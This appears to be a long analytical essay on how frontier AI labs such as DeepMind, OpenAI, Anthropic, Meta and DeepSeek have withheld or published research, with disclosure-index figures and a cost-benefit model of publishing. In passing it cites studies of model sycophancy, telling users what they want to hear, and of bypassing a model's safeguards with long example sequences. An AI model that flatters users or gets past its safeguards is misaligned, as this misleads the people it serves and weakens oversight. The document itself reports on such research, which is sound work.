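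Dean's 2023 rule had no time limit, since a paper had to wait for a product. The six-month embargo is predictable but long for this field. If authors have to wait it out before submitting to ICLR, where review takes three to four months, acceptance comes nine or ten months after they finish the work.

DeepMind also stopped some papers altogether, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Joshua Berkowitz's blog post *Shifting Tides* describes one that compared Gemini unfavourably with GPT-4 and another that revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT. DeepMind allegedly blocked the second to avoid seeming combative. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also mentions both kinds of work. All three accounts are based on the same Financial Times report, which relies on anonymous sources. If they are right, DeepMind restricted evaluation and security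 research as well as capabilities research, including two papers that would not have shown a competitor how to build a better model.

DeepMind responded to the ChatGPT case by saying that it follows responsible disclosure policies, which give a company time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. That would justify a delay, but not a permanent block. DeepMind also argued that the new process helped researchers by making clear early on which work they could publish, and pointed out that it still published hundreds of papers a year. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company maintained it was still committed to publishing. Publishing hundreds of papers a year is compatible with the scientists' account, because the embargo applies only to work that DeepMind considers strategic.

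### The AlphaFold team

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up the team behind AlphaFold, its most celebrated published work. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and DeepMind made more than 200 million of its predictions public. Two of its creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Over the previous year, DeepMind had moved most of the original paper's authors to other work, including Gemini-related projects, enzyme design, genomics and nuclear fusion. Some went to Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company with the same parent.

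Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science research, confirmed that its strategy had changed. For nine years, he said, DeepMind had built each science project around one major problem with a clear goal. It now concentrates on Gemini-based systems that can help scientists and eventually automate part of their research. His remarks appear in 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the report. According to the same summary, nearly a quarter of the paper's full-time DeepMind authors had left the company. Nolan cites a higher figure from the data firm Zeki, 13 of 29 named authors, perhaps because Zeki counted a different group.

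The headline of Moon (2026), *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*, overstated what happened. The public database and prediction server are still available, and many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier, according to a DeepMind spokesperson in Randolph (2026), *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*. John Moult, a biologist who co-founded the contest that demonstrated AlphaFold's ability, was not surprised that DeepMind had moved on from a problem it had largely solved. By then, other scientists had reproduced and extended much of the work.

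DeepMind did not withdraw anything it had published. The reorganisation may still reduce what it publishes, because staff who move from protein science to Gemini join the part of the company with the strictest publication rules. Before he left Google, Jumper worked in a group trying to improve its models' programming ability. In June 2026 he announced that he was joining Anthropic, and two other AlphaFold researchers followed him.

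### Anthropic's line between safety and capabilities

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company had no tradition of publishing its recipes, but its founders had followed one in their previous jobs. Anthropic says in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that members of its founding team developed scaling laws, the formulas relating a model's performance to its size and data, and led the work on GPT-3. OpenAI had published both in detail.

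The company set out its own policy in the same document, which appeared six days before the GPT-4 report. It divides its research into three types:

- Capabilities research makes AI generally better at any task, for example by making language models more efficient or improving reinforcement learning.
- "Alignment capabilities" research develops methods of training models to be more helpful, honest and harmless.
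- "Alignment science" examines how well those methods work and whether a model really is aligned, meaning that it has the aims its developers intended.

Anthropic wrote that it generally does not publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had been similarly cautious with the original Claude, which it trained in spring 2022, used for safety research, and released only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A year later Albergotti reported that Anthropic was committed to publishing all its safety research but held back capabilities findings for competitive reasons. Both motives lead to the same decision about any given paper, so readers can't tell from the publication record which matters more.

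The policy also depends on deciding which research counts as safety. Anthropic acknowledged that people in AI safety disagree about reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique OpenAI used to steer GPT-4's answers. It makes a model both easier to control and more attractive as a product. Anthropic classes it as safety research and argues that later safety methods would have been impossible without it. Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles, falls into the same category. Anthropic published that method in 2022, although competitors could use it to improve their chatbots. Anthropic therefore classifies research by its purpose, and some of the work it publishes has considerable commercial value.

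Anthropic publishes much of its research outside conferences. Its studies of the inner workings of language models appear on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, and shorter reports appear on its Alignment Science blog. It posts other papers as preprints. Some also reach conferences, including a study at ICLR of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, and one at NeurIPS on bypassing a model's safeguards with a very long series of examples. Anthropic releases its models with long system cards. The card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes the training data as a mix of public web pages, licensed and contracted material, data from users who had opted in, and text generated by Anthropic. It does not give the model's size, the number of training tokens or the compute used.

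Anthropic's openness has declined little because it was low to begin with. The company has published a large amount of safety research throughout, but it has never made Claude's training recipe public.

### Meta's open models and their end

In February 2024, Albergotti could still describe Meta as the "lone outlier" among leading AI companies because it made its research public and let almost anyone use its Llama language models.

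Meta published the first Llama paper, *LLaMA*, in February 2023, the same month as Dean's announcement at Google. The paper lists seven sources of training data with the share of each, from 67% for Common Crawl to 2% for the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. It also gives the architecture, the learning rates and the chip-hours. The largest model had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, as many as Chinchilla. Meta offered the weights only to approved researchers for non-commercial use, but somebody leaked them online about a week later.

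Over the next two versions, Meta loosened its restrictions on the weights but disclosed less about the training data. Most businesses could use Llama 2, released in July 2023, free of charge, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission. Its paper described the training data only as 2 trillion tokens from publicly available sources. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) was more detailed about almost everything else. Meta reported that its largest model had 405 billion parameters and had taken 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and it reported how often its chips had failed. It also said that about half the data was general knowledge and a quarter was mathematics and reasoning, but it did not name the datasets. Meta was the most open of the big American companies, but it posted all these papers as preprints and did not need a conference to publish its main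 models.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 with a blog post and a model card but no technical report, though it again made the weights available to download. The card gives the number of parameters, the approximate number of training tokens and the chip-hours, but not the experiments and detailed settings that had made the Llama 3 paper useful to other developers. In July Mark Zuckerberg, who had defended open-source AI in an essay a year earlier, wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

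Meta also tightened control over publishing at FAIR, its research laboratory, where Yann LeCun had once called publishing a requirement. The Information reported in October 2025 that FAIR's papers now needed an additional internal review, and that the change had upset some staff. LeCun announced the following month that he was leaving to start a company. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence group, without releasing the weights, but said it hoped to open later versions.

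Newer American companies have made fewer promises about publishing. Elon Musk's xAI released the weights of its model Grok-1 in March 2024, but not the training data or training code. After leaving OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, with a safe superintelligence as its only planned product. The company's founding statement is largely a recruiting notice. It invites researchers to do their life's work there but, unlike OpenAI's 2015 announcement, contains no promise about publishing that work.

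### DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba

The most detailed accounts of models near the frontier have recently come from China. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, published a technical report with its V3 model in December 2024. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6*ND* approximation, with active parameters as *N*, gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ training operations. DeepSeek also published the learning rates, the number of layers and how it used lower-precision arithmetic to reduce computation. It put the final training run at 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price. That figure excludes earlier research and failed experiments, and DeepSeek did not disclose their cost or name the datasets it used.

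A month later, DeepSeek explained how it had taught a model to reason, which OpenAI had largely kept secret for o1. DeepSeek's R1 could work through problems in a similar way, and the company released the weights with a preprint describing the method. In the basic version, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a simple program gives each answer a reward, for instance for a correct final result. The training procedure then scores each answer relative to its group:

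*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*. Training makes answers with a positive *A*ᵢ more likely and those with a negative *A*ᵢ less likely. DeepSeek applied this method to V3 without first showing it examples of human reasoning, and the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

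*Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025 after peer review by eight experts. In response to their comments, DeepSeek toned down language that made the model sound human, clarified technical details such as the kinds of data used, and added material on safety. It also disclosed that training R1 had cost about $294,000 on top of the cost of V3. GPT-3 had already gone through peer review at NeurIPS, although *Nature*'s news staff believed R1 was the first major language model to do so. R1 was still a rare case of reviewers examining a leading model after the big American labs had stopped submitting theirs. The review improved the public account of R1 but could not affect its release, because people had been downloading the weights since January.

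Moonshot, a Beijing company, has combined open weights with technical reports in a similar way. For Kimi K2, in July 2025, it disclosed that the model has about a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. It also described a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and explained how this had prevented sudden jumps in the loss during training. Like DeepSeek, it did not list its data sources. Moonshot has since said that it removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The weights followed in November 2026.

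Alibaba releases the weights of some models and withholds others. Its Qwen3 technical report, from May 2025, covers models with up to 235 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, and anyone can download the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. But Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025 and of Qwen4-Max in November 2026. Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) that Alibaba was presenting Qwen4-Max as a rival to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

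## How much less do frontier labs publish?

A retreat from publication can be measured in three ways: by volume, by how much a lab discloses about its strongest models, and by influence, meaning how many of the most-cited papers its researchers write. DeepMind defended its publication rules by citing the hundreds of papers it still publishes every year, but a lab can keep its volume high while withholding everything important about its best model. The evidence of a retreat is clearest for disclosure. The figures on influence also suggest one but rest on a small number of papers, and studies of volume disagree.

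### Scoring companies on disclosure

Since 2023, a group of mostly university researchers has published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they tell the public about their flagship models. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, with notes on what a company would have to publish to satisfy each one. Of these indicators, 34 concern the resources used to build the model, such as training data sources and computing power. The rest concern the model itself, including its risks and how the company tested it, and what happens after release.

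The team asked 23 companies to report on their own practices. Seven of the 13 it later scored supplied a report. For the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, the researchers searched for public information with help from AI agents, whose findings they checked by hand.

The average score was just over 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the first edition's 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI lost 14 points in a year and Meta lost 29. Companies revealed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models and how that use affects the economy. None adequately explained how much its training data overlapped with the tests it ran on its model. OpenAI had examined this problem at length for GPT-3 in 2020.

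The index covers data sources, energy use and social impact as well as how models are built, so a company gets limited credit for describing its architecture and training recipe. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30 although they had released the weights of their flagship models, and DeepSeek had published far more of its recipe than OpenAI or Google. Because the index is so broad, OpenAI's 14-point drop doesn't prove that it disclosed less about how it trains models, and the system cards are better evidence of that.

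### How far the changed indicators matter

The 2025 edition was the first to revise the original indicators, as the researchers acknowledge in their summary, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, 2025). The new questions about data are more specific. To answer them, a company has to name its top five sources for each way of acquiring data, whether it found the data in public, licensed it, collected it from users, paid people to create it or generated it with a model. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore lose points.

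The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were added in 2025, and all four scored in the bottom half. The published figures allow a rough estimate of their effect. The 13 companies averaged 40.69, for a total of about 529 points. Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored about 59 together, because the average for those two and Meta was 30 and Meta scored 31. Without the four newcomers, the other nine companies averaged (529 − 87) / 9, or about 49, which removes roughly half of the fall from 58. The 49 and 58 are still not strictly comparable, because the 2024 average covered 14 companies and the team did not score all of them again.

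The 2024 average was also high partly because of how the researchers collected information. In 2023 they used only what was already public, but in 2024 they required companies to submit reports, in which each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. These disclosures account for most of the 21-point rise between the two editions. A company that didn't prepare a report the following year could easily score lower again.

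| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 | Supplied a report in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 | Yes |
| Anthropic | −5 | No |
| Google | −6 | Yes |
| OpenAI | −14 | Yes |
| Meta | −29 | Yes |
| Mistral | −37 | No |

The French company Mistral may have lost some of its 37 points because it did not take part, but OpenAI and Meta did supply reports. Harder questions also cannot easily explain why Meta lost 29 points and Google only six, unless the new questions happened to suit Google. A company's rank within a year depends less on how hard the questions are, and the ranks changed too. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta ranked first and OpenAI second in 2023, but by 2025 Meta ranked last and OpenAI second-last.

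Some reductions in disclosure are clear without the scores. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the amount of computation used to train its model (6 × 10²³ operations) and estimates of the energy used and the resulting emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these, though it still had one of the three highest scores. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Stanford HAI reports that British lawmakers scrutinized Google's long delay in documenting Gemini 2.5. The 18-point fall in the average score is a poor estimate of how much disclosure declined across the industry, but disclosure did decline at Meta and probably at OpenAI.

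### Missing code and parameter counts

Developers also withhold the training code for most notable models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, they released no training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and open-source training code for only four. The two groups were about the same size in 2020, but by 2023 developers were withholding the code for most notable models.

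The research group Epoch AI selects the notable models by hand for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for high citation rates, so the list is not a complete count. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 of the 95 models. The mix of developers has also shifted toward companies over the past decade. Companies alone built 87 of the 2025 models, and universities alone built one. If academics share their code more readily than companies do, this shift would have lowered the proportion of models with training code even if no company had changed its habits.

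Training code is also only one part of how a model is made, so a lab can release a model without the code and still document it fairly well, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models.

Parameter counts are more direct evidence about the frontier labs. Stanford HAI found that the largest reported counts had stayed near one trillion for three years. It suspects that models kept growing during that time, since the frontier labs had stopped reporting their counts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also don't disclose the size of the training data or the length of training for several of their most resource-intensive models.

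Outsiders can still estimate training compute. Epoch calculates it from the hardware and how heavily the developer used it, or from the architecture and the amount of data, much as the 6*ND* formula does. If Epoch has neither set of details, it can infer compute from benchmark scores by comparing the model with others whose compute is known. An estimate based on benchmark scores cannot be used to study how much performance a given amount of compute produces, because it already assumes a relationship between the two. The figures in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper had allowed outsiders to study that relationship directly.

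### Companies among the most-cited papers

Stanford HAI also uses the bibliographic database OpenAlex to identify the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year. The number with only industry authors was 17 in 2021, 19 in 2022 and six in 2024, while industry's share of notable models kept growing.

The 2024 list is less settled than the 2021 list because its papers have had less time to collect citations. This would exaggerate the decline only if company papers were slower than university papers to attract citations, since the 2024 papers are all about the same age and are ranked only against one another. Chance is a bigger worry because the numbers are so small. Three or four more company papers in the top 100 would change the 2024 figure considerably.

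The definition of an industry paper matters more. The AI Index puts papers that company and university researchers write together in a separate category. Google contributed to seven of the top 100 papers in 2024 and Microsoft to five, but only six papers had authors from industry alone, so at least one of Google's papers had a co-author from outside industry. If no paper had authors from both Google and Microsoft, at least six of their twelve papers had such a co-author. The fall from 19 to six could therefore mean that companies stopped publishing some of their most influential work, or that they now write more of it with universities.

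The ranking also depends on what the database contains, and Stanford HAI cautions that such databases omit some research. Other researchers could cite the GPT-3 paper in the usual way, but a lab that describes its next model only in a system card may lose its place in the ranking, even if many people read the card. The lower figure would then reflect a change in the kind of document labs publish, as well as in how much attention their work receives.

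### Papers from private AI companies

John Ioannidis, who studies scientific practice at Stanford, and his colleagues posted the broadest count of papers from private AI companies on the preprint server bioRxiv in July 2026. In 2015 Ioannidis had drawn attention to the lack of peer-reviewed research from Theranos, a blood-testing company later exposed as fraudulent, and he wanted to know whether AI start-ups showed a similar pattern. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. The team searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints from all 317 private AI companies valued above $1 billion that had existed between 1998 and 2025. It counted a paper only if a company researcher was its first or corresponding author, since these positions suggest a substantial contribution.

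The search found 2,077 papers, of which 1,389 were peer-reviewed and 688 were preprints. More than half of the companies had no qualifying papers. Together, the companies accounted for about one in a thousand AI papers published in 2025. The top 5% of companies received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had five or more qualifying papers.

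That last figure is easy to misread. The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, but most of them would get no credit for it under the team's rule. A researcher could be a middle author on twenty papers and have none that qualify. Many of OpenAI's 4,500 employees also have jobs that would never lead to a paper.

The study leaves out Google and Meta because they are publicly traded. It also leaves out blog posts, where Anthropic and OpenAI publish much of their safety research. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, whom 许 quotes, thinks the choice between a journal and a blog matters little. He cares more about whether a company has released enough code, data or model weights for others to verify its results and build on them, which a count of papers can't measure.

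The news report also gives no trend over time. OpenAI's share of the citations covers its whole history and may come largely from older papers, such as the one on GPT-3. Ioannidis and his colleagues showed that most highly valued AI start-ups contribute little to the scientific literature. But many of those companies probably never published much, so their low output is not evidence of a retreat.

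### Industry's share of conference papers

Three studies of conferences follow changes over time. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) looked for papers with at least one author from industry. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) counted papers that acknowledged company funding. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) counted papers that company and university researchers wrote together. All three studies include AAAI and IJCAI, long-established conferences that cover the whole of AI.

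| Study | Papers examined | Conferences | Highest industry share | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coakley and colleagues | 56,800 from 2014–2024 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI | 2018–2021 | Notable decline by 2024 |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | About 49,800 from 1998–2022 | Ten, without NeurIPS | 11% in 2020 | 9% in 2022 |
| Yamauchi and Katsurai | 20,549 from 2010–2023 | AAAI, IJCAI | 2020–2021 | Decline by 2023 |

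The three teams agree on the timing, which is reassuring because they used different definitions and largely different methods. Their findings are less informative about the frontier labs. Yamauchi and Katsurai found that Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba took part in the most joint papers, with more than 500 each, while Google had 57 and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made the top ten. Gnewuch and Ruas relied on acknowledgements, so they could miss papers by company employees with no outside funder to thank. They suggest that big technology companies may be turning to their own channels, but add that a lower share of funded papers does not necessarily mean a smaller presence in AI research.

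Secrecy also cannot fully explain the decline, because industry's share began to fall before OpenAI published its GPT-4 report in March 2023 and before Google told its researchers to hold papers back. Those decisions may have prolonged the decline.

A growing field could produce the same pattern without any company publishing less. When industry's share of papers fell from 11% to 9%, the number of industry papers would have fallen only if the total had grown by less than about 22%, since 11/9 ≈ 1.22. The five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, so company researchers could easily have published more papers each year and still lost share. In one passage, Coakley and colleagues write that the number of industry papers has declined since the peak, but the chart they refer to shows percentages.

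Other studies point to growth. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports a rising share of papers with industry collaboration in most of the five subfields it covers, although the rate in the general AI field was only around 25%. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), the estimated number of AI preprints written only by industry researchers rose by about 105% between 2023 and 2024 and by another 20% in 2025. The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on how the researchers allocated papers with unknown affiliations. This increase is compatible with a falling industry share at conferences, since companies can post preprints without submitting them anywhere and university output grew even faster.

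### More open papers, more closed models

Coakley and colleagues also measured how well authors documented their work. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to record which of seven things each paper provided, such as code, open datasets and a description of the hardware, and they checked a random sample of 160 papers by hand. Among papers reporting experiments, the share that linked to their code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024.

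Documentation improved in company papers too. University papers were better documented until 2017, but from 2018 onwards papers with industry authors did better in most comparisons. Over the whole period, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the company papers still reaching conferences may be essentially academic research, or work whose code no longer gives the company a competitive edge. If so, company papers at conferences have become more open because the labs no longer submit their most valuable work.

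The conferences' rules may have contributed little to the improvement. The researchers compared trends before and after each conference introduced a reproducibility checklist or similar guideline. Documentation improved faster afterwards in only 15 of 35 comparisons, about what one would expect by chance. Descriptions of hardware were an exception, particularly at NeurIPS, where the annual increase in the share of papers that included them went from 0.8 percentage points to 11.7. The study could not account for authors choosing a conference because of its requirements. Still, the hardware result suggests that a checklist can work when it covers something that authors can easily supply but had mostly neglected.

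### Google's 175 papers

Google's recent record suggests that frontier labs have not simply left the conferences. Google Research (2025) announced more than 175 accepted papers at NeurIPS 2025, about 3.3% of the 5,290 papers the conference accepted. That is about a twelfth as many as Ioannidis's team found for 317 companies over nearly three decades, although the team used a stricter authorship rule. A study of corporate publishing that leaves out Google therefore omits a very large publisher.

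A competitor would learn little about Gemini from most of the papers in Google's total. The total includes any paper with a Google author, and many have co-authors from universities. Many are theoretical, on subjects such as convex optimisation, privacy and online learning. Others deal with chess puzzles, sign language or reconstructing three-dimensional scenes.

A few papers are closer to the company's main business. One studies how well DiLoCo, a method that reduces communication during the training of language models, works as models grow. Another, *DataRater*, is about learning which data to train on. Its authors include Jeff Dean, who had announced Google's stricter publication rule in 2023. Some capabilities research evidently still reaches NeurIPS despite Google's restrictions, but outsiders cannot tell from these papers whether Google used either method for Gemini, or at what scale.

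### Putting the counts together

A lab can publish more papers while keeping its methods secret. IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (October 2026) reported on OpenAI's mass release of AI-generated proofs, which the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin feared would discourage young scholars. Seven hundred papers is about a third of the total that Ioannidis's team found for all 317 companies up to 2025. OpenAI disclosed very little that year about how it trained GPT-6 Astra, even though its paper count would make it look much more open than before.

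There is strong evidence that OpenAI and Google disclose less about their best models than they did between 2020 and 2022, and that Meta has disclosed less since Llama 4. There is also fairly good evidence that industry's share of papers at major conferences is smaller than it was around 2020. These studies don't establish whether frontier labs publish fewer papers, because none gives a yearly count for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic or separates capabilities research from other work.

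Even a count of that kind would miss some of the change. A six-month embargo may move a paper from one year's total to the next, but once the embargo has been in place for a while, the annual totals look normal again, even though competitors still get the results half a year late. A paper that a company blocks altogether never enters the count, and outsiders learn of it only if somebody talks to a journalist. Comparing what a lab's researchers wanted to submit with what the lab let them submit would best reveal a retreat, but only the labs have those records.

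## Why do labs withhold capabilities research?

A frontier lab that finds a better way to train models can publish the method, delay publication or keep it secret. Publishing helps the lab recruit, adds to its reputation and lets outsiders improve the method, but it also helps rivals catch up. Companies that withhold such work usually cite competition, safety or both. OpenAI cited both in its GPT-4 report.

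### Weighing the gains against the lead

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes what a company can gain by publishing. Researchers like to work where they can publish, partly because papers show other employers how good they are. Bostrom thought this motive was probably strongest among the most capable young researchers. Publishing also lets managers compare in-house research with outside standards. A company may even profit from an idea that everyone can use if it owns something the idea makes more valuable. Bostrom's example is a mining company that invents a way to reach its own difficult ore. An AI company with an unusually large supply of chips could benefit from a public training method in the same way.

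Publishing does not end a company's lead at once, because rivals need time to copy the method. They might also have found it without the paper. So a company gains by publishing if

*G* > (*d* − *k*) × *w*

where *G* is the total value of recruits, reputation and outside improvements, *d* is the number of months rivals would need to find the method themselves, *k* is the number they need to copy it from a paper, and *w* is the value of one month's lead.

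All the figures in this example are invented:

| | Small market | Large market | Large market, six-month embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from publishing (*G*) | $12 million | $120 million | $60 million |
| Months for rivals to find the method (*d*) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Months to copy it from a paper (*k*) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Months of lead lost | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Value of a month's lead (*w*) | $1 million | $500 million | $500 million |
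| Loss from publishing | $4 million | $2 billion | 0 |
| Net result | +$8 million | −$1.88 billion | +$60 million |

In the small market, the company should publish unless a month's lead is worth more than $3 million. In the large market, the gains from publishing are ten times as big, since good recruits are worth more to a bigger business, so the company should publish straight away only if a month's lead is worth less than $30 million. But a four-month lead in that market is worth $2 billion, an average of $500 million a month.

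An embargo lets a company delay publishing a method until rivals have found it anyway. The company then loses none of its lead and still gets some of the benefits of publishing, though another team may already have taken the credit. DeepMind's six-month embargo on strategic papers makes sense by this reasoning, but if rivals would need two years to find a method, publishing it after six months would give up 18 months of the company's lead. Companies therefore have the most reason to keep their most original discoveries secret for a long time.

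The formula may also explain why some companies remain open. A company behind the frontier has little lead to lose and a reputation to build, which fits DeepSeek and Moonshot. The formula also fits Alibaba's choice to withhold the weights of its flagship model, Qwen4-Max, while releasing those of other models. Meta made its money from advertising when it published the Llama papers, so it had less model revenue to protect than OpenAI did.

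AI may be changing the comparison. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who says that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI-powered effort to solve it first. Tao worries that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas. If AI helps rivals copy a method faster, *k* falls and publishing becomes less attractive. But AI can also help rivals find the method themselves, which lowers *d*, so the overall effect could favour either publishing or withholding.

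### What the transformer cost Google

People in the industry usually cite Google's transformer paper as an example of published research that helped a competitor. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) reported that the new design scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation on BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. The design beat earlier systems and took much less time to train because it processed the words of a sentence in parallel. In *Transformer* (August 2017), a post on Google's research blog, one of the researchers, Jakob Uszkoreit, recommended the design as particularly well suited to understanding language. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the transformer within about a year.

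Josh Albrecht, the chief technology officer of the start-up Imbue, told Albergotti that by early 2024 most of the largest and most successful AI companies were building on published work from Google or universities. When Albergotti asked the head of a major AI company whether it would publish its own discoveries, the executive looked at him as if he were crazy.

Google's experience is weaker evidence for secrecy than this suggests. Google had the transformer first and had more than five years to launch something like ChatGPT before OpenAI did. Publishing the design gave away a lead, but Google had made little use of that lead in chatbots. Other researchers might also have reached the design before long, because university researchers had already published the attention mechanism at its centre. Google benefited in turn from OpenAI's published research, which DeepMind's Chinchilla paper built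 on.

In 2017 a Google manager would also have struggled to assign a large value to *w*. The paper reported better translations, and nobody was selling a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. ChatGPT showed managers how much a lead in language models could be worth, which helps explain why Google tightened its rules within weeks of the launch.

### Why patents were little help

A patent is supposed to let an inventor publish an idea and still profit from it. According to the working paper *Who owns AI* (2020), a common strategy among top AI developers was to accumulate patents while sharing research with the open-source community. Microsoft held the most machine learning patents in the United States and also released source code.

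Google patented the transformer too. It received the American patent in October 2019, according to Patent Leaderboard's *Ashish Teku Vaswani*, a page on one of the inventors. Google received another on 17 January 2023, listed in Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents All Time*, for a version that uses only the decoder, the half that generates text. OpenAI's GPT models use this type of design, and ChatGPT had already been public for seven weeks. Neither patent stopped OpenAI, Meta or DeepSeek from building transformers.

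Nur Ahmed and Mohamed Abdalla argued in *Science* in July 2026 that patents protect AI methods poorly, and there are several possible reasons. An inventor has to describe the method well enough for a skilled person to use it, so a patent gives rivals much of the information a paper would. American courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, including mathematics, and a rival can often change a design enough to avoid a narrow claim. Enforcing a patent is even harder, because a company that trains models on its own computers can use a patented training method without anyone outside knowing, especially if it no longer publishes its methods. A patent holder that sues may also face a countersuit from a competitor with many patents of its own.

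A trade secret does not have to be disclosed and does not expire, but employees can take what they know to a competitor, so secrecy mostly delays competitors. Bostrom noted in 2017 that staff and interns who change jobs spread ideas between laboratories. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. The researchers who went from AlphaFold to Anthropic could not lawfully take Google's confidential files, but they took their experience with them.

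### The safety case for secrecy

Once people have read about a method, a company cannot withdraw it the way it can withdraw a model from its own servers. Publication also makes the method available to every developer at once, including those that take the fewest precautions.

Bostrom was mainly concerned with very advanced AI and how to make it do what its designers intend. If every developer has the same algorithms, more of them will be close to the front. Suppose a leading company has finished such a system and needs six more months to make it safe. If it is a year ahead, it can wait and still be first, but if it is only a month ahead, waiting would mean losing first place, perhaps to a less careful developer. Having more competitors near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards, and harder for all of them to agree to stop.

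Safety measures that make a system less useful raise the same problem. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Only a company far ahead of its rivals could accept that handicap, and only for a while. He also doubts that AI systems would keep one another in check even if there were many of them, since developers who share code may build systems with the same flaw.

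*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examined deliberate misuse. It responded to the debate over GPT-2, in which people on both sides had borrowed ideas from computer security. Security researchers often publish software flaws, usually after warning the manufacturer. This tends to help defenders, because a programmer can often fix the flaw within weeks and send the repair to every user over the internet.

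Many kinds of AI misuse exploit weaknesses that cannot be patched like software. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's reliance on voices to recognise one another. Software that detects AI output offers only limited help, because an attacker can train a model to evade it, and checking every telephone call would require surveillance and a great deal of computing power.

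In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, the effect of publishing a paper depends on how much it adds to what attackers already know, whether they could use it, and whether defenders could do anything useful with the same information. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the idea but would not have found it alone. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the idea anyway, and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They tentatively conclude that publishing would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of AI cases.

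This reasoning applies fairly strongly to capabilities research. A method that halves the computing power needed to train a model lets groups with half the budget train the same model, and some of those groups will have no safety staff. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their framework could also cover people who cause harm by using a technology carelessly, as well as those who do so deliberately.

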